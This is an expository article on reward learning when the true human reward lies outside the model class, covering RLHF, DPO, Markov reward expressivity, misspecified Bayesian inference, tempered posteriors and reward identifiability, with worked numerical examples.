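# Reward learning when the true human reward lies outside the model class

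## Realizability and the three ways a reward learner can lack the truth

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers a numerical objective for an artificial agent from people's behaviour or preferences. It is useful because objectives are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express either task as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what people wanted.

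Every such method searches a fixed set of candidate objectives, for instance all weightings of a few hand-picked features or all settings of a neural network, and returns the one that best accounts for the data. Most of the mathematical guarantees for these methods assume that the set contains the true objective. This assumption will often be false because what people want is complicated.

### Rewards, policies and human data

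A reward function $R$ gives each outcome, action or response a number for how good it is. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, for choosing: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. For tasks with many steps, researchers usually describe the surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities of moving from state to state. The worth of a policy is then its expected total reward,

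$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The regret of a policy is the true reward it loses by comparison with the best available policy.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from $R$ and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way and infers $R$ from observed behaviour. For this it needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward gives rise to that person's choices. The simplest assumes perfect choices. A more forgiving one is Boltzmann rationality, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

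$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Their choices are nearly random when $\beta$ is near zero and approach perfect reliability as $\beta$ grows.

Preference learning uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. Its standard behavioural model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference in reward:

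$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta = 1$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations the same way, as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a policy-training step after preference learning. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual pipeline, a language model first learns from good examples and then produces pairs of answers $y$ to each prompt $x$. People mark the better answer in each pair. A reward model $\hat R$ fits these labels by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry, and the policy then trains to maximise

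$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this training step, and is zero only when the two are equal. The penalty partly serves to keep the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy has a closed form, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\hat R(x,y)/\lambda)$, so an extra $\lambda$ of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e$, about 2.7. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, which gives $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels in any comparison between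 answers to the same prompt. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), therefore trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the truth is in the model class, the set of candidates that the learner can return. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the class and $R^*$ for the true reward, it reads $R^* \in \mathcal{F}$. Its failure is misspecification. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, point out that the best candidate in a misspecified class can stay wrong even with unlimited, noiseless data. They measure the failure by the worst error of the best candidate, in effect

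$$\zeta = \min_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \max_{x,a} |R(x,a) - R^*(x,a)|.$$

The realizability assumption can apply to the reward or to the policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, note that two-stage RLHF needs the true reward to be in the reward class, whereas DPO needs the optimal policy to be in the policy class. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes a similar distinction for demonstrations, between assuming that the reward belongs to a known class and assuming that the demonstrator's policy does while leaving the reward arbitrary. Theorists often secure realizability by working with linear rewards or with a table that has a free entry for each pair of prompt and answer. Realizability is harder to secure in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system in which a policy of 175 billion parameters was trained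 with a reward model of 6 billion.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they model, considers a Bayesian learner. Even without realizability, the learner's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $-\log P(h)$, where $P(h)$ is its initial belief in $h$. No such bound holds for its estimates of hidden quantities. A reward is hidden because only choices can be observed, so predicting choices well is weak evidence that the learner has found a good reward.

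### A feature is missing from the reward class

Suppose a courier's true reward for a route is its speed minus 3 times its noise, where noise means disturbance to sleeping people. A learner watches the courier and considers only rewards of the form $w \times$ speed.

By day nobody is asleep, so both routes have noise 0. One has speed 3 and is worth 3, and the other has speed 1 and is worth 1. The courier always takes the faster route, so "faster is better" predicts every choice. Randomness in the choices would not expose the problem either. If the courier followed the Bradley–Terry model and took the faster route 88% of the time, $w = 1$ would reproduce that rate exactly and would pass a test on new daytime choices.

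At night, one route has speed 4 and noise 2, and the other has speed 2 and noise 0. Their true rewards are $4 - 6 = -2$ and $2$, but the learned reward scores them 4 and 2. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore takes the loud route and gets 4 less true reward than the quiet one would give. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the courier would choose the loud route less than 2% of the time, while the learned reward predicts 88%.

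The learned reward matches the true one on the data but is wrong where the agent uses it. Hong and colleagues' measure, $\zeta$, also depends on which routes it covers, and it is zero over both day routes. Over all four routes, the best weight is $w = 1/7$, which still leaves an error of about 2.6 on at least one route.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same problem in a general form. The learned reward is $\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is true acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the preference data. In the paper's two-point example, the reward looks predictive in training, but RLHF on it lowers the rate of acceptable answers.

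In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people tried to teach a physical robot to stay away from their bodies, but its features included distance from a laptop and not distance from a person. Where the two distances were correlated, the robot learned to avoid the laptop. When the researchers combined all the demonstrations, the laptop explanation fitted only slightly better than its rivals, and the robot's confidence stayed low. A learner can therefore sometimes detect that something is missing, but not when a correlated feature explains all the data, as speed does by day.

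A wrong reward class does not always do much harm, though. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes several such tests in a simulated continuous task. In one, the learner's features omitted the products of state variables that the true reward depended on. Another froze three cost weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. Freezing the weights did almost no harm, because they belonged to the features that the behaviour exercised least and the method already suppressed those directions. The harm depends on whether the agent will ever act where the missing part affects the reward.

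### The right reward, read wrongly

Even when the reward class contains the true reward, the learner may reject it because the behavioural model, the rule that turns rewards into choices, is wrong. The learner always fits a reward and this rule to the data together, so the pair can be misspecified even when the reward class is not.

In an essay on IRL with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. If the learner's model assumes people have full knowledge of the world, wanting a walk explains the trip much better than wanting a drink at the cafe. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work might hold a false belief, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. Adding features to the reward would not fix this, since the error is in the model's assumptions about what the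 person knew.

A reward learner also makes an assumption about which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner never sees these options when it learns from demonstrations, and may get them wrong. If it wrongly assumes that the person could have taken a better route, it will look as if the person did not want to take it.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives Boltzmann rationality from the requirement that the odds between two options depend only on the difference $d$ in their values, whatever other options are available. If the odds are written as $\psi(d)$, comparing three options gives $\psi(d_1)\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1+d_2)$. If better options are always more likely to be chosen, $\psi$ must be exponential. Pitis offers this as a standard for designing agents, explicitly not as a description of people, and adds that it fails when options resemble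 one another.

That failure can easily make a learner misread the reward. Suppose a person is indifferent between a fast route and a quiet one and takes each half the time. A second quiet route opens, nearly identical to the first, and the person now takes the fast route half the time and each quiet route a quarter of the time. A Boltzmann learner infers from the 2 to 1 odds of the fast route over either quiet one that the fast route has an extra reward of $\log 2/\beta$, although the person does not prefer it.

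Practitioners patch these models where they can. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one video clip is clearly better. Such patches make the model more accurate, but Skalse and Abate argue that some misspecification of this kind will always remain, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

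### No reward of the assumed form exists

Adding features or correcting the behavioural model can work only if some reward of the assumed form is right. The usual form is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, not on how the agent got there. For preferences over short clips of behaviour, Christiano and colleagues state that this requires one clip to be preferred to another whenever its summed reward is higher.

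In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One way to state a task is as a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher value under the reward than every unacceptable policy. Suppose the task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, in a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, and no Markov reward gives all four a higher value than every other policy.

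A smaller case shows why. There are two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. Suppose Bob passes through both states whatever he does. The value of a policy is then a sum of two terms, one for the action in each state. Writing $V_{12}$ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second,

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22},$$

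because both sides add up the same four terms. The two acceptable policies on the left cannot both beat the two unacceptable ones on the right. Whether an action is good in one state depends on what Bob does in the other, and a Markov reward cannot record that.

Abel and colleagues proved the same for tasks that rank policies and for tasks that rank trajectories. They also found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In an experiment, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, so the counterexamples are not isolated cases. We can't infer from this how often human wishes cannot be captured by a Markov reward, because random sets of policies in tiny environments are a poor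 sample of what people care about.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. Preferences over histories must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about time, which requires that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Alice's wish for different actions breaks the axiom about time. A goal such as "maximise this quantity while keeping the average of that one above a limit" can break the classical axioms instead. For preferences stated directly as orderings of policies, Abel and colleagues had given counterexamples, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions.

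Some of these failures can be repaired by enriching the state. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group removed the two-action counterexample this way. In the grid, a reward for repeating the direction of Bob's first move is easy to write if the state includes that direction. A claim that no reward exists therefore always means that no reward of a given form exists over a given description of the world.

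### When the truth is a candidate and the learner still misses it

Two other sources of error produce similar symptoms even when the true reward is in the class and the behavioural model is correct. One is a failure of identifiability, which means that even unlimited data of the given kind would not single out the true reward. Suppose the courier's learner has a wider class, speed minus $k$ times noise for any $k \geq 0$, which includes the true reward, $k = 3$. Every daytime route has noise 0, so every value of $k$ predicts the same daytime choices. The ambiguity causes harm at night, when rewards with $k$ below 1 rank the loud route higher and those with $k$ above 1 rank the quiet route higher.

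Other ambiguity is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences between answers and the same optimal policy, so a learner doesn't need to tell them apart. Identifiability theorems show which ambiguities matter.

The other source is too little data. Suppose the learner has the wider class, watches the courier at night, and already knows the weight on speed. Under Bradley–Terry, the courier takes the loud route just under 2% of the time, so there is roughly a 70% chance that the learner never sees it do so in 20 night choices. If that happens, the best-fitting $k$ is infinite, which is the right direction but far too large. More nights bring the estimate down towards 3.

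Suppose two learners are trained only on daytime data. One is restricted to speed, and the other has the wider class but happens to settle on $k = 0$. Both return the same reward, fit the data perfectly, and make the same mistake that night. Only night choices can separate them. With enough of those, the learner with the wider class arrives at $k = 3$. No weight on speed can reproduce the combined day and night choices, so the speed-only learner settles on a compromise, its pseudo-true reward, which depends on the mix of day and night choices in the data.

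## What a learner converges to when every candidate is wrong (1966–2017)

The speed-only learner's compromise is an instance of a general result in statistics that is much older than reward learning. Whatever the candidates describe, if none of them is true, a learner that fits by likelihood normally converges to the one whose predictions are closest to the true distribution in KL divergence.

Bayesian learners give each candidate a prior probability and update it to a posterior probability as data arrive. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a fixed set of candidates, which depends on the model, the candidates the prior allows, and the actual distribution of the data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) studied maximum likelihood,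 which selects the one candidate that makes the data most probable. White made the KL interpretation central, whereas Berk had mentioned it only in passing. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the Bayesian result to classes that a finite list of parameters cannot describe. For these classes, the speed of convergence depends on the size of the class and on how much prior probability lies near the best candidates.

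### Why the nearest candidate wins

Suppose the observations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are independent draws from a true distribution $p^*$, and candidate $\theta$ gives observation $z$ the probability $p_\theta(z)$. By Bayes' rule, the log of the posterior odds between two candidates is

$$\log\frac{\pi(\theta \mid z_{1:n})}{\pi(\theta' \mid z_{1:n})} = \log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi(\theta')} + \sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{p_\theta(z_i)}{p_{\theta'}(z_i)}.$$

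The prior term stays fixed while the sum grows. By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(z)}{p_{\theta'}(z)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_{\theta'}) - \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The log-odds in favour of the candidate with the smaller divergence therefore grow in proportion to $n$. Maximum likelihood works the same way without the prior. The average log-likelihood of $\theta$ approaches a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_\theta)$, so the candidate with the highest likelihood approaches the one with the lowest divergence. With infinitely many candidates, the averages must converge for all of them together, which is why the theorems need technical conditions.

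The smallest divergence is zero if the truth is in the class, and the learner then finds the truth. The derivation also holds when the smallest divergence is above zero, so a learner whose class excludes the truth converges just as firmly to something false.

### A coin with two false candidates

A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the learner considers only 0.5 and 0.8, with equal prior probability. The divergences, in natural-log units (nats), are

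$$0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\log\tfrac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020, \qquad 0.6\log\tfrac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\log\tfrac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105.$$

Each flip adds the difference, about 0.085, to the expected log-odds for 0.5. After 100 flips the expected log-odds are about 8.5, which is odds of about 4,700 to 1 in favour of a false candidate. The flips would still favour 0.8 if 67 or more landed heads, which happens about 9% of the time. After 1,000 flips, the expected log-odds are about 85, and the flips almost never favour 0.8.

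The learner therefore grows more certain of 0.5 as the flips accumulate, and is practically sure of it after 1,000, even though neither candidate is true. The odds compare 0.5 only with 0.8, so they carry no information about whether both are wrong. A separate test of fit would rule out 0.5, because a fair coin gives an average of 500 heads in 1,000 flips with a standard deviation of about 16, and the 600 heads expected from the actual coin are more than six standard deviations above that average.

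A learner may not converge to a single candidate if two are equally close to the truth. For example, a coin may be fair when the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.25 and 0.75. The log-odds between the candidates are $\log 3$ times the excess of heads over tails. This excess is a random walk with no drift, so the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in one candidate and near-certainty in the other. Berk gave an example in which the posterior also never settles. According to Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, the limiting behaviour with three or more equally close candidates and a continuous prior is still an open problem.

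### The pseudo-true reward depends on the cases sampled

For a reward learner, the data are choices in situations $x$, and the divergence is an average over the situations that occur in the data. If $D$ is their distribution, $P^*(\cdot \mid x)$ the person's actual choice probabilities, and $P_R(\cdot \mid x)$ the probabilities that the behavioural model predicts from reward $R$, the pseudo-true reward is

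$$\tilde R = \arg\min_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_R(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Bradley–Terry fitting and DPO are both projections of this kind, one onto a class of rewards and the other onto a class of policies.

Because the fit averages over $D$, changing $D$ can change the learned reward, even with the same person, the same class and unlimited data. In the courier example, the faster route is 2 units faster by day and at night, so a reward of $w \times$ speed predicts the same chance of taking it, $\sigma(2w)$, at both times. The courier takes it 88% of the time by day and just under 2% at night. The best $w$ makes $\sigma(2w)$ equal to the overall rate at which the courier takes it, which depends on the share of daytime choices in the data. The table also shows the true reward lost per trip if an agent maximises the learned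 reward on the same mix of trips.

| Daytime share | Pseudo-true $w$ | Agent's route | Average loss | Loss with the other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.68 | always the faster | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.07 | always the faster | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | −0.10 | always the slower | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | −1.08 | always the slower | 0.2 | 3.6 |

When half the choices come from the night, the learner infers that the courier slightly dislikes speed. If the sample included a few more daytime trips, it would infer the opposite.

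### The best predictor can be the worse guide to action

In the 60% row, the agent acts on exactly the mix of trips that the learner saw, and $w = 0.07$ predicts the courier's choices better than any other weight. Even so, any negative weight would have led to a better policy, with an average loss of 1.2 instead of 1.6.

This happens because likelihood and regret weight the two situations differently. A wrong choice loses 2 units of reward by day and 4 at night, so a night counts twice as much towards regret. But the courier takes the better route 88% of the time by day and 98% at night, so a night counts only slightly more than a day when predicting choices. A learner that fits choice probabilities therefore gains little by giving up accuracy on common, low-stakes cases to improve on rarer, high-stakes ones.

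A model that predicts well may not suit its intended use, and this problem also arises outside reward learning. Grünwald and van Ommen's supplementary material to a paper on regression gives a standard example. The usual model with Gaussian noise leads to the mean, which minimises squared error. If mistakes are instead measured by their absolute size, the best prediction is the median, which can be far from the mean. White likewise warned that the limit he derived may or may not be right for the particular parameter of interest.

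### A regression that gets worse when half the points are perfect

The convergence theorems hold only under certain conditions, and a simple model can behave badly when those conditions fail or before there is enough data for the theorems to take effect. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) showed this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* for Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a number $Y$ from inputs and assumes the noise is equally large for all inputs.

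In their simplest experiment, the candidates were polynomials of degree 0 to 50. Half the data points had a random input between −1 and 1 and a $Y$ that was noise around zero. The other half were at $(0,0)$. The true curve was therefore the flat line $Y = 0$, which was in the class, had substantial prior probability, and was the nearest candidate in KL divergence. The only false assumption was that every point had the same noise level. In reward learning, the counterpart is a class that contains the true reward but is paired with a behavioural model that wrongly assumes the person is equally reliable in every situation.

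With the points at $(0,0)$ included, the learner overfitted after 100 data points and put its probability on complicated curves, even though those points lie on the curve it should find. The main experiment had 50 independent inputs, of which four mattered. Standard Bayesian averaging had about three times the squared error of the best candidate until roughly 100 data points, and it was overconfident about its accuracy. The same method performed excellently when the noise was equal everywhere.

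The method did recover with enough data, but it needed far more with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from their experiments that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, but they do not prove it. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

Many different curves keep their posterior probability because their average predicts the data better than the best single candidate does, even though each curve is a poor candidate on its own. The flat line must use a single noise level, which is too large for the points at the origin and too small for the rest. The curves are close together near the origin and spread out elsewhere, so their averaged prediction is narrow where the data are exact and wide where they are noisy.

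Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. After about 90 data points in one run, the averaged prediction was so far ahead of the best candidate that the chance of such a lead would have been below $e^{-30}$ if the model and prior had been right. This is consistent with the bound on a Bayesian learner's total prediction loss described earlier, which applies to the averaged prediction and not to the individual candidates.

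Hypercompression requires that a mixture of candidates can be closer to the truth than any single candidate. The coin meets this condition because a mixture with weight 2/3 on 0.5 and 1/3 on 0.8 predicts the true probability, 0.6, exactly. But with only two candidates, the odds soon drift away from that mixture. A large class of flexible curves can sustain such a mixture for much longer.

### The repair and its limits

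Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to temper the likelihood, which means raising it to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid z_{1:n}) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(z_i)^\eta.$$

At $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary Bayes, and at $\eta = 0$ the learner ignores the data. Values in between make it learn more slowly. With $\eta = 0.5$, the coin's odds of 4,700 to 1 become about 68 to 1.

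Slower learning helps because, below a critical $\eta$, the tempered posterior is mathematically the same as an ordinary posterior for a different model that does contain the truth. If $\tilde\theta$ is the nearest candidate, the new model assigns each $\theta$ the distribution

$$p^*(z)\left(\frac{p_\theta(z)}{p_{\tilde\theta}(z)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

At $\theta = \tilde\theta$, this equals $p^*$. The construction works as long as the total probability is at most 1 for every $\theta$. For the coin, this requires $0.6 \times 1.6^\eta + 0.4 \times 0.4^\eta \leq 1$, which holds for $\eta$ up to about 0.38.

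In practice nobody knows $p^*$, so the learner has to choose $\eta$ from the data. Choosing it in the usual Bayesian way fails, because this scores the averaged prediction and so rewards hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order and picks the $\eta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \pi_\eta(\cdot \mid z_{1:i-1})}\big[-\log p_\theta(z_i)\big],$$

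the expected loss from predicting each point with one candidate drawn at random from the current posterior. A single candidate cannot profit from the mixture. In the polynomial experiment SafeBayes chose $\eta \approx 0.4$ and performed very well. In the main experiment it needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, which is what one would expect when half the points carry little information.

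Tempering can thus bring the learner back to the nearest candidate, and an $\eta$ well below 1 is a useful warning that the model is wrong. But tempering cannot bring the learner closer to the truth than the nearest candidate. Mildner shows that tempered and ordinary posteriors, where they converge, accumulate at the same candidates whatever the learning rate. In the courier example, no value of $\eta$ would add noise to the reward.

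Tempering also does not make the learner's stated uncertainty trustworthy. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that once the posterior has concentrated, changing $\eta$ has almost no effect on predictions, so it cannot correct predicted probabilities that are wrong because the model is wrong. It can help in small samples. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reports that under misspecification, a 95% Bayesian interval for a parameter no longer covers even the pseudo-true value 95% of the time, and that a single learning rate cannot generally fix this for all parameters at once.

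How to set $\eta$ also remains unsettled. One recent proposal compares the data with simulations from the fitted model, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a Gaussian linear model with known noise, this check gives the same result for every $\eta$. Even the direction in which to adjust $\eta$ can differ. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) notes that Bayesian neural networks typically predict better with a sharpened posterior, whereas SafeBayes flattens it.

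A more radical repair replaces the log-likelihood with the task's own loss, such as absolute error in the mean-and-median case. With a suitable learning rate, the learner can then find the best candidate for that task, though not one that is best for several unrelated tasks. For a reward learner, the task's loss is regret, which the learner cannot compute from observed choices without knowing the true reward.

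## Which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart (1999–2022)

Measuring how far a pseudo-true reward lies from the true one requires knowing which differences matter. Identifiability theorems sort rewards into equivalence classes, which are sets of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which policies are best. An error matters only if it puts the learned reward outside the true reward's class. Much of the difficulty comes from rewards that are equivalent in the environment where the learner observed behaviour but not in the one where an agent later acts.

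### Potential shaping

Designers often add hints to a reward to speed up learning, and a careless hint can change which policy is best. If an agent gets a bonus for every step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away from it, walking back and forth may pay better than arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives each state a number, with zero for states where the task ends. The reward

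$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

then has the same optimal policies as $R$. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ Each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Whatever the agent does from $s_0$, its total reward changes by the same amount, so the ranking of its options stays the same.

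Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can make a suboptimal policy look best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that if the potential is each state's value under the best policy, every state is worth zero under the shaped reward.

Suppose a door connects a hall and a kitchen. At each step a person either stays or pushes the door and moves to the other room. A step that starts in the kitchen earns a reward of 2, each push subtracts 1, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The best policy is to push in the hall and stay in the kitchen, which gives the hall a value of 1 and the kitchen a value of 4. Using these values as the potential gives the shaped reward in the last column.

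| Room and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall, push | −1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, stay | 2 | 0 |
| Kitchen, push | 1 | −2.5 |

The two columns produce the same behaviour, though they look like different motives. In the first, the person likes the kitchen and finds the door a nuisance. In the second, the person dislikes lingering in the hall or leaving the kitchen, and doesn't mind the door.

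### Zero explains every optimal policy

Shaping is only part of the ambiguity when the demonstrator chooses perfectly. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In the version where rewards depend only on the state, write $R$ as a list with one number per state, $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ for the same table under the observed policy. The policy is optimal exactly when

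$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of following the policy from each state. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead to states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action.

A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because every action is then equally good. If two rewards each make the observed behaviour optimal, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. If rewards may depend on the action, a reward of 1 for whatever the person did in each state and 0 for anything else also makes that behaviour optimal, without explaining why the person chose it.

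Ng and Russell chose among the many rewards that fit the observed policy by preferring one under which that policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the all-zero reward, but the preference for wide margins is the designer's choice and isn't based on the data.

### Choosing the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that a better experiment would remove. They called two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the given states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Rewards that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states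 are behaviourally equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Potential shaping also preserves optimal policies in every environment, but it is missing from this list because Amin and Singh remove the ambiguity by assumption when they allow only a smaller class of rewards. The shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ normally depends on two states and on a particular discount factor, so a shaped reward usually falls outside that class.

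Amin and Singh proved that a learner can recover the reward, up to scale and shift, from a logarithmic number of experiments if it can choose any transition probabilities and observe an optimal policy in each resulting environment. To see why so few can suffice, suppose the learner already knows the best and worst states and assigns them rewards of 1 and 0. It builds an environment where a person in any other state can either stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. The person stays only if the state's reward is at least $p$. The policy reveals this choice for every state, and $p$ can differ between states, so each experiment halves the range of possible values for all the unknown rewards at once. Ten experiments narrow each range to about a thousandth.

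Few learners have that much control. Amin and Singh showed that when a learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, always picking the most informative one next is close to the best possible strategy. No number of experiments can rule out the zero reward, so their definition of success makes an exception only when the person's true reward is constant.

### What noise reveals

Perfect choices show which action is best but not by how much. Choices that are noisy in a known way also reveal the size of the difference. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed a demonstrator who maximises total reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, or unpredictability, of the choices. This person takes every action some of the time, with probability

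$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big),$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there, both including the entropy term. As Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, a constant reward no longer explains everything. Under this model, someone who cared about nothing would choose at random.

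Suppose the learner knows $\lambda$, $\gamma$, the transition probabilities $T$ and the exact policy. For every function $v$ of the state, Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward produces this policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The policy does not restrict $v$, so one number per state remains free. The two rooms have four unknown rewards, but the policy provides only two independent probabilities, one per room. It does not determine how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads.

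In a one-step problem, such as answering a prompt, the last term disappears. The remaining ambiguity is an amount that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues found the same harmless ambiguity for DPO.

### A locked door

In the two-room example, an agent trained on the shaped reward behaves optimally while the door works. If someone then locks the door from the hall side, pushing from the hall leaves the agent where it is. The best response under the true reward is to stay in the hall, which gives 0 per step. But the shaped reward still gives 0 for pushing and −0.5 for staying, so the agent pushes at the locked door forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step.

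This does not contradict the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, because their formula uses the state the agent reaches. For a failed push it gives $-1 + 0.5 - 1 = -1.5$, which is worse than staying. But the table has only one entry per room and action, and its entry for pushing holds only if the push leads to the kitchen. Letting the learner's rewards depend on the next state would not help, because a push never fails when the door is open, so no observation determines the reward for a failed one.

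Watching the person at the locked door would distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. With the door locked, both actions lead back to the hall, so they differ only in immediate reward. With $\lambda = 1$, a person with the true reward stays 73% of the time, and one with the shaped reward stays 38%.

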